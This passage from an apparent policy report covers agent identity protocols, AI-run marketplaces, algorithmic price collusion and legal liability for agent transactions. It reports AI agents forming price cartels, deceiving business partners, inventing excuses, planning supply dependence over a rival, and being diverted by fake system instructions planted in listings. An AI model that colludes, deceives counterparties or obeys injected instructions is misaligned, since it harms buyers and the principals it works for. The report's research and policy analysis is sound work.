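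Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. At a standard web address, each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its name and skills, where to send messages, and how callers must prove their identity. The box-finding agent could learn from the seller's card how to contact the seller's sales agent, so a programmer wouldn't have to build a special connection.

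Neither protocol establishes whether the other agent is trustworthy. Operators write their own Agent Cards, so a fraudster's card can describe an honest seller. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it since the operator signed it, but doesn't make its contents true. A2A also leaves it to other systems to decide what an agent may do.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that gains access to an MCP server can use every tool on it, because the protocol has no separate check for each tool. An agent that connects to look up stock might also be able to cancel orders, unless the seller adds its own controls. MCP also doesn't link a tool call to the approval that justified it, so an investigator might find out which agent cancelled an order but not whether anyone had allowed it.

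Some developers are trying to fill these gaps. MCP-I, an extension that the Decentralized Identity Foundation received in March 2026, would let agents carry signed credentials from one service to another.

### Which standards are finished

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of this work. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions are basic, such as what information an agent's identity should include and how an agent can prove its authority. NIST received more than 600 responses, but the project was still only planned as of November, according to the description of Galluzzo's (2026) conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

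The project wouldn't solve the shop's problem even if NIST finished it soon, because Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents that companies use internally and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. They say later phases could cover agents that deal with the public.

NIST (2026) finished guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. The advice is useful for agents, but it concerns tokens in general and doesn't settle how to represent a chain of agents. NIST has also observed that many of the security problems with agents' identities are ones that identity systems have had for decades.

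The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has received a draft called AIMS. The draft combines existing methods so that each running agent has a short-lived credential, signs its requests and remains linked to an owner. It is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed, the security section was only a placeholder.

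AIMS builds on more mature components, including SPIFFE, which gives running programs temporary identities after checking details such as where they are running. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards together in production. Block's experience shows that the approach can work within a company, but it doesn't show that a seller can verify an agent belonging to someone the seller doesn't know.

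The OpenID Foundation has standardised a method called CIBA that lets an agent request approval on a user's phone long after the user last logged in. This could suit an occasional large purchase, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with requests from highly active agents. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST of a gap between what users and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have built.

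Researchers have also proposed extensions to the foundation's login standard, including OIDC-A and the framework in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). OIDC-A is a research proposal, despite the "1.0" in its title.

| System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access to a service | Standard in wide use |
| SPIFFE | Gives temporary identities to running programs | In production use |
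| MCP and A2A | Connect agents to tools and to one another | In use, with gaps in authorisation |
| AIMS | Combines existing standards to identify agents and their owners | Early draft in April 2026 |
| OIDC-A | Adds agents and chains of delegation to a login standard | Research proposal |
| NIST demonstration project | Shows companies how to apply identity standards to agents | Planned in November 2026 |

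### Signed web requests and payments

Many agents use neither MCP nor A2A and load web pages as a person would. Bots have traditionally identified themselves by including a name in each request, but anyone can copy the name. A signed request is harder to fake. The bot's operator publishes a public key, the bot signs its requests with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature.

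The IETF published the underlying method, HTTP Message Signatures, as a proposed standard in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to adapt the method for bots. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for the websites it serves.

If the refund request carried one of these signatures, the shop could confirm that it came from, say, OpenAI's agent, but not which user had sent the agent or whether she wanted the money in a new account.

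A payment needs better evidence of what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 organisations, uses signed documents called mandates to record this consent. If the customer is present, she approves the exact goods and price. If she wants her assistant to buy something later, she signs conditions, such as brown boots in her size for less than €120 before Sunday. A separate mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved.

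A mandate lets the shop show what the customer approved if she later disputes the payment. It is less useful if they disagree about whether a reddish pair counts as brown.

The payment protocol x402 lets agents make very small payments to one another for services such as data. Ruan lists Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa and Stripe among its backers. A seller who receives an x402 payment knows that the agent could pay, but needs other evidence that the agent's principal approved the purchase.

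Lists of backers and partners are weak evidence of adoption. The figures of 50 for A2A and 60 for AP2 count organisations that supported a launch. They don't show how many sellers check agents' credentials or how many purchases depend on those credentials. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale. The planned projects and unfinished drafts of 2026 give little reason to change that judgement.

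### Privacy, large platforms and owners who refuse

The first objection is that identifying agents means collecting information about people. An assistant that uses the same ID everywhere could leave a trail of its user's purchases, medical questions and political interests, much as cookies do. Criminals could use the trail to pick targets, and a government could force a company to reveal who was behind an agent. Both of Chan's papers acknowledge these dangers, and the second adds that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

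Shops don't always need to know the name of the person behind an agent. An agent could prove that a real person answers for it without revealing who that is, and a trusted intermediary could keep the name for use in a dispute. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing what else the credential contains or letting shops link its visits. But stronger privacy makes it harder for shops to warn one another about a dishonest agent, and an intermediary's records can leak.

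A sensible compromise is to ask for more identification from agents that can do more damage. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments with IDs, mainly for large financial transactions and for agents that contact people. Agents without IDs would still be able to use services, perhaps with tighter limits. The shop could answer anyone's question about opening hours but require proof of the customer's approval before changing the account that receives a refund.

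The second objection is that identifiers could strengthen large technology companies. If most shops accept only IDs from Google or OpenAI, people who run their own agents may have to switch to one of those companies. The operator of an ID system might also reject competitors' IDs, or prevent agents from taking their good reputations elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't take its Yelp reviews to Google.

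Open standards would help, as would a free service that issues IDs to anyone. Chan and Kolt's paper suggests Let's Encrypt as a model, which automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, so a small site can get one without paying a large company. But a website certificate only has to show who controls a web address, while a shop may want to know who will pay for an agent's mistakes. Rules requiring large platforms to accept one another's IDs could also help, similar to the European Union's Digital Markets Act rules for messaging services.

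Poor standards can be hard to replace once everyone depends on them. The internet's main system for directing traffic between networks doesn't verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the system. This is a reason to test agent identifiers on a small scale before requiring them everywhere.

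The third objection is that the people most likely to cause harm won't identify their agents. A scammer can run an agent without an ID, borrow someone else's ID or use a company that doesn't issue IDs. Agents that break into systems are also unlikely to identify themselves. When Hugging Face found an intrusion in July, it didn't know that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

Services can give unidentified visitors less access. A telephone company could require an ID before an agent makes calls, and a bank could require one for large transfers. These requirements wouldn't stop a determined scammer, whose agent may pose as a person, but they would make it harder to run a thousand agents.

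Investigators may also be able to trace an agent that has no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting a signal, called a canary, into material the agent reads. The company that runs the agent can then search its records for the signal and find the user. The simplest canaries are distinctive pieces of text, and the researchers report almost perfect detection with them when the owner isn't trying to hide. For owners who do try to hide, the researchers built canaries into the meaning of the text, so that the signal survives paraphrasing and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its job.

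This method can trace an agent only if a company keeps records and is willing to search them. It can't identify someone who runs an openly available model on a private computer. To guard against such agents, the shop has to limit what an unidentified sender can do. For example, it could ignore the new bank details and refund the card the customer used to buy the boots.

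## Running markets in which agents buy, sell and set prices

The customer may get a bad deal when her assistant orders new boots from the shop's sales agent, even if the shop can verify the assistant and her permission to buy. The sales agent may bargain better than her assistant, the listing may contain a false claim, or every boot seller's software may have settled on the same high price.

The operator of a marketplace, such as Amazon or eBay, decides which agents may enter and how offers reach them, so fair access depends mainly on the operator. A consumer authority acts against sellers who mislead buyers. Once people shop through assistants, the authority also has to ask whether an assistant is loyal, meaning that it looks for what the shopper wants rather than what earns its developer a commission. A competition authority tries to ensure that rival sellers set their prices independently.

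### Bargaining between unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which agents did all the bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval.

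Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the Opus-only runs was real, in that the employees later met to exchange what their agents had traded. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

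Stronger agents got better terms. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For items that sold in at least two of the four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so either advantage was about a fifth of a typical purchase. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was, with the same owner and the same buyer both times.

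The employees barely noticed the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who did so.

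The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and a professional seller would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. The survey results are a warning for consumer authorities, which often learn of problems from complaints, because a customer who pays $2.45 too much and considers the deal fair won't complain. An authority could find the gap only by doing what Anthropic did and sending different assistants to buy the same goods.

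Agents in the experiment also made honest mistakes of the kind an authority would have to classify. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a move to a new home to explain a late reply. If an agent made up a detail like that in a listing for boots, it could be a false statement to a buyer even if nobody at the shop meant to deceive.

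### Why the first offer often wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulated a larger market with imaginary goods. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers tested models from several developers and ran each experiment five times.

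The score for a purchase was its worth to the customer minus its price. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing if it missed one. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and a meal that costs $20 on average. A restaurant that offers both for $18 leaves her $22 better off (40 − 18). One that charges $15 but has no outdoor tables leaves her $15 worse off, and an assistant that looks only at prices would choose it.

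Assistants did well when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash coming close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Assistants did worse when they had to write their own search queries, and worse still when the list of results was longer. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

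The assistants strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, although GPT-4.1's assistants chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third when hiring contractors. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. So the assistants were able to compare options, but they often bought before a second offer arrived.

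In such a market, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from lowering its price. The operator could remove that advantage by collecting offers for half a minute and then releasing them together in random order, though customers would wait slightly longer. The search results give some reason to expect this to work, since the leading models treated businesses evenly when they saw them all at once.

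The researchers also had some businesses lie in their descriptions. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted fake system instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. All these models are more than a year old, and the simulated market had no reviews or repeat customers to punish dishonest businesses.

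Consumer law already covers invented awards, but it is harder to apply to instructions hidden in listings for AI agents to read. The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices, for example, generally depend on whether a practice would mislead the average consumer, who may never see an instruction written for her assistant. An authority could argue that the seller misled her through the assistant, but to find the instruction, its inspectors would first need to read listings in the form that agents receive.

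### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them 6. They share 100 buyers, who always choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. At a price of 10, each seller serves 50 buyers and earns 200.

If one seller cuts its price from 10 to 9, it serves all 100 buyers and earns 300 that round, 100 more than if it had kept its price at 10. The other seller matches the cut in the next round, and from then on each earns 150, which is 50 less per round than at the old price. After two rounds at the matched price, the first seller has lost its gain, and each later round leaves it further behind. A seller that expects its rival to match has a reason to stay at 10, even if the two have never communicated. The buyers then keep paying 1,000 in total for goods that cost the sellers 600.

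Software strengthens this effect by reacting faster. Suppose the rival matches after only a tenth of the round. The first seller earns 30 before the match and 135 after it, or 165 in all, so the price cut already loses money in the first round.

High prices are normally harder to sustain when there are more sellers. With eight sellers, each earns 50 a round at a price of 10. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 300 for one round, then 37.5 a round after the others match it. The lower earnings take 20 rounds to cancel out the initial gain of 250, so the temptation to cut is much stronger than with fewer sellers.

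Anthropic found collusion in groups of three to eight agents. It told each agent to maximise its own profit in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

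Matching prices alone don't prove a lack of competition. In the two-seller example, both sellers would charge the same if competition had driven their prices down to 6.01. To tell the two situations apart, an authority needs to know the sellers' costs, or what happens when one of them cuts its price.

### Vending machines that form cartels

Agents colluded explicitly in the July round of Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation in which they run competing businesses, and the round showed how easily such collusion can break down. The company Andon Labs gave three models a vending machine each at the same location and let them email, trade with and pay one another for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, the models knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, because the agents used human names.

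Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes three AI models selling bottled drinks that cost each of them $1.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

A one-cent cut is more tempting than the cut in the two-seller example. If one of those sellers charges 9.99 instead of 10, it earns 399 in that round instead of 200. After its rival matches the cut, each earns 199.5 a round, so the first seller would take almost 400 rounds to lose its gain. The rival has to do more than match such small cuts to discourage them. If it drops its price to 7 and the first seller has to follow, each earns 50 a round, and the first seller loses its gain within two rounds. Cartels therefore tend to need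 a believable threat of a price war, which Sol's partners apparently lacked.

Price collusion by Anthropic's models has fallen and then risen again. In February, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and no longer deceived its business partners. It also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

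Anthropic says agents colluded in its own pricing game because agents that behave alike naturally stop competing. Similarity can't be the whole cause, because the models in July came from three developers. It doesn't always help agents collude, either. In another Anthropic game, agents that could have gained by cooperating all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another in the same round.

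The goal researchers give the agents probably matters too. The Arena scores them only on final bank balance. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated auction in which the agents' instructions were to maximise profit and didn't mention collusion. Models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to set minimum prices. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63, the most any buyer would pay.

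A shop that tells its pricing agent only to maximise profit should therefore expect it to try to collude. The shop can add a rule against discussing prices with rivals and search the agent's messages for breaches. But Anthropic's second experiment suggests that agents may keep prices high without messaging each other. The change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 also suggests that a shop can't rely on a model to behave as well after the next update.

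### What competition law can reach

Competition law usually prohibits firms from coordinating prices only if they have some form of agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser category that still requires contact between the firms. A petrol station that matches the price posted across the road breaks neither law. This is sensible when people set prices, since a court could hardly order a business to ignore its competitors.

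Sol's emails look like an agreement. If real companies' agents exchanged them, the companies might argue that none of their staff had agreed to anything. That defence seems weak, because a company chooses to let its agent write to rivals and profits from the result, but many courts would be considering the question for the first time. The two sellers who stay at 10 are a harder problem, because their buyers pay as much as a cartel's would but there are no messages to serve as evidence of an agreement.

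Enforcers have so far focused on cases in which competitors had an agreement or shared a supplier. In 2015, the US Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins, who had agreed with other poster sellers on Amazon to fix prices and written software to carry out the plan. In 2024, the department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using private data from all of them. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents.

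California went slightly further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It covers any pricing method that uses competitors' data and is shared by two or more businesses. The law bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs proceed with a lawsuit without alleging facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the businesses acted independently. Two shops whose pricing agents run on the same developer's model might fit the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. None of these measures clearly covers separate agents that learn from public listings to keep prices high.

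A law against high prices as such would require authorities to decide what every price should be. They could instead examine how pricing agents behave. An authority with access to two sellers' agents could run them together in a simulation, force one to cut its price and watch whether the other punishes it. The authority would have to repeat the test whenever a seller changed its agent's model or instructions.

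Market operators can also change the conditions that make price cuts unprofitable. If a marketplace hid each new price from rival sellers for one round, the seller that cut to 9 would gain 100 before rivals could respond. If rivals could match the cut instantly, that seller would earn 150 instead of 200 from the start. Rivals could get around the delay by posing as customers, and honest sellers would be slower to match a genuine bargain. Still, Huang and colleagues' experiments with competing agents suggest that changing the rules is more promising than asking agents to be fair.

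### Giving agents an economy of their own

The most ambitious proposal is to build separate markets for agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The paper describes these economies by their origin and by how permeable their boundaries are. A sandbox economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, or spontaneous if it grows out of many people adopting agents. Its boundary is more permeable the more it and the human economy affect each other.

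Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal were both intentional markets. Magentic Marketplace was sealed off from the real economy because its food orders were simulated, while Project Deal was permeable because people handed over real goods, such as snowboards. Ordinary shopping by agents is developing spontaneously and is fully open to the real economy. The Google DeepMind researchers expect the whole agent economy to develop this way unless somebody intervenes.

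One proposal is to use auctions to divide scarce resources fairly among people whose agents differ in ability. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid with it for things such as computing power, access to data or a place in a queue. The bids show how much each user wants something, and they determine the prices.

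A fair result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, in which nobody would swap their purchases and leftover money for somebody else's. Suppose two travellers start with 100 credits each. The first traveller's agent buys a room by the beach for 60, leaving 40 credits. The second traveller's agent buys a room near the station for 20, leaving 80. The result passes if the first traveller prefers the beach room and 40 credits, and the second prefers the station room and 80.

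Equal budgets may not be enough to make the auction fair, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or use what it buys more efficiently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Project Deal supports this concern. Everyone there started with $100, but people with Opus agents still got better terms. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

The case for partly separating agents' markets from the human economy is mainly about safety. A failure in agents' markets could spread to the human economy before anyone intervenes, as fast automated trading has shown in financial markets. A separate currency, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, would put a barrier between the two. Tomašev and colleagues don't want complete separation, because an agent economy with no connection to the outside world would be useless to people.

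The barrier between the credit economy and the real one weakens once agents can pay for real goods. Suppose the operator gives every user 100 credits and forbids their sale. One traveller's agent could still offer another's a $10 gift card to let it win an auction at a low price. If credits effectively cost 10 cents each, a traveller who spends $50 this way has the equivalent of 600 credits to use against other people's 100. Users no longer have equal budgets, and losses in one economy become losses in the other.

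The operator could cap exchanges, ban side payments and remove agents that break the rules. These measures could work where the operator controls everything the credits can buy. For example, a university might give each research group's agents equal credits that can only be spent on time on its computers. But when agents shop in open markets, they already have payment systems that work with ordinary money, and sellers can leave a market whose credits they don't want. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they call permeability a collective property that no single actor controls.

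Partial separation therefore looks workable for sharing resources inside an organisation or a closed marketplace, and for testing agents before release. It is a poor fit for ordinary purchases such as boots, where capping each payment and delaying large ones can slow a failure without a second currency.

### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

A shop can also try to block agents altogether. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is an early test of how far the law will support this.

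Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's products could not enter the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to include a label in the browser's requests that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it.

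Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers extra items. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but an appeals court paused the order.

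On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The customer was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason.

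The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the judges limited their conclusion to the facts before them, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent into any shop. A court could rule differently on an agent that opens the shop's pages from its developer's servers. In 2016 the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook on users' behalf after Facebook had told it to stop.

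Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and The Fashion Law expects companies to rely on such terms more often (*Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*). Those terms bind the customer, so enforcing them could mean closing the account of someone who only wanted help shopping. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve an agent that it can recognise and block.

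*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out of its store and left the August ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from the store. Amazon had also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how Comet and those servers work, so evidence against Perplexity's description of them could reopen the question of who accesses the store.

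Shops can have good reasons to refuse an agent. The Australian gym whose booking system accepted a change that broke its own rules would have been better off refusing the agent that made it. But Amazon sells its own AI agents, and a marketplace of its size can influence which assistants people find useful. If a small boot shop refuses a customer's assistant, she can buy elsewhere, but if a dominant marketplace admits only its own assistants, she may lose the one that would have compared its prices with other sellers'.

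The missing label shows how this conflict can undermine efforts to identify agents. Honest identification helps a shop stop abuse, but a developer has little reason to label its agents if the shop will use the label to block every outside agent. A workable rule would require agents to identify themselves and require large marketplaces to admit them unless the marketplace can show a specific harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers. Neither the hacking laws nor Amazon's terms of service include such a rule, so a legislature or competition authority would have to create it.

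## Assigning legal responsibility for harm caused by several agents

When agents make a bad deal, somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a traveller asks her AI assistant to reserve a hotel room she can cancel for free, because her employer hasn't yet approved her leave. The hotel's agent offers three nights for €900 at its "flexible" rate, which lets guests change their dates but not get a refund. The booking platform's agent shortens this to "flexible cancellation". The assistant takes this to mean free cancellation and pays. Her employer then refuses the leave, and she can't travel on any other date.

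The hotel won't refund the traveller because it turned another guest away. One of the parties has to lose €900 on a booking that none of them wanted. The traveller wanted a refundable room, the hotel wanted a guest who would turn up, and the platform wanted two satisfied customers.

A court would need to decide whether the contract binds the traveller, whether anyone misled her, whether any agent was a defective product, and what she can prove. Each question falls under a different set of rules.

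### Who is bound by the booking

The traveller could argue that she never agreed to these terms, since no person saw them before the assistant paid. Patel observes in *Contracting by Agent* that assent is harder to locate when spread across an agent's settings, permissions and actions. The traveller told the assistant to book and gave it her card, but the outcome depended on how the assistant interpreted two words.

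Her argument would probably fail under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024. It says a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it, even if automated systems made it with each other. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it, but more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

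The model law also links each action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a way to do this, for example in the platform's rules, their agreement applies. Otherwise the law attributes the action to whoever used the system for that purpose. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The booking would therefore most likely count as the traveller's, even though another company runs her assistant and the result surprised her.

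She might still escape the contract, because the model law leaves the consequences of an action to other rules. One optional article would stop the hotel from relying on the booking if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The second condition is harder to meet, because the hotel's agent received an ordinary booking at its usual rate. She would have a much better case if the assistant had written "on condition of free cancellation" in its message.

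The Singapore Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Quoine v B2C2* also favours the hotel. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault in its systems caused its software to buy ether for two customers at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, whose trading program was offering ether at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the normal rate according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

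Since the programs couldn't know anything in the legal sense, the court examined what B2C2's programmer knew. It asked whether he had written the program knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and intending to exploit the mistake. He hadn't, so the contracts stood. The court added an example that closely resembles the hotel booking. If B tells A something false, and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who doesn't know about the false statement, A's contract with C is still valid. Here the traveller is A, the platform is B and the hotel is C, so the traveller would have to seek her €900 from the platform.

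According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, one judge, Mance, disagreed and would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see an obvious and fundamental error. That test would cover a price 250 times too high, but probably not an ordinary hotel rate with a misleading label.

The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when a less predictable AI system makes a contract without human involvement. Suppose the hotel's agent had detected the assistant's misunderstanding and accepted the booking anyway. If the court considered only what the hotel's staff and programmers knew, the hotel could keep the money.

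Companies can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, developed with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft as of May. The hotel and the platform could use such terms with each other, but the terms cover only contracts between businesses, so they wouldn't protect the traveller.

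### Why the law of agency fits software badly

If the traveller had used a human travel agent, the law of agency would apply. She would be responsible for deals she had authorised, and for deals the hotel reasonably believed she had authorised because of something she said or did. An agent who went beyond his instructions might have to compensate her or the hotel. The law can divide the loss among the traveller, the agent and the hotel because it can make any of them pay.

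Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that American courts won't treat AI agents as independent legal actors, partly because agents can't pay damages or appear in court. An assistant also can't accept a legal duty to put the traveller's interests first.

The company that provides the assistant could accept such a duty. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that a buying agent can exceed its authority by filling gaps in its instructions, and that a provider acting as its customer's legal agent takes on duties of loyalty. But a provider can deny this role in its terms of service. The model law doesn't settle whether the provider has the role, because it leaves agency law in place and doesn't cover the relationship between users and providers.

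American judges have so far preferred to call such software a tool, as the appeals court did in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling set no general rules for AI agents. Treating software as a tool works well when one person uses one tool, but the hotel booking involves three tools and three users, and each user can blame the other two.

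### Who misled whom

The traveller's best claim is against the platform, whose agent changed "flexible" to "flexible cancellation". Courts have already rejected the defence that a company isn't responsible for what its AI system tells customers.

An early example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

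Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The traveller could probably prove most of this against the platform. Reliance would be harder to prove, because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself, while she read nothing. A court might treat her assistant's reliance as hers, but it would then have to decide whether the assistant should have opened the hotel's full terms. The tribunal didn't expect Moffatt to check one part of a website against another, but a judge might expect more of software that can do so in seconds.

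The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further in May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. A chatbot for the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify had wrongly described two of the company's doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The court held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial acts, because the company had enough control over the chatbot, as shown when it fixed the chatbot after the complaint, and was also responsible for its contractor.

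The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims and to pay €260 in warning costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal. Other German courts have ruled similarly. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling about a false statement by the chatbot Grok, and TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* covers a ruling from Munich.

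Under a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that defendants can still dispute causation and argue that others share the fault.

The platform would make that argument. It couldn't blame its own software, but it could blame the hotel's unusual label or the assistant's reading of it. The Hamm court also left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. If the assistant had asked, "Free cancellation is included, correct?" and the platform's agent had agreed, the platform could say the question caused the error.

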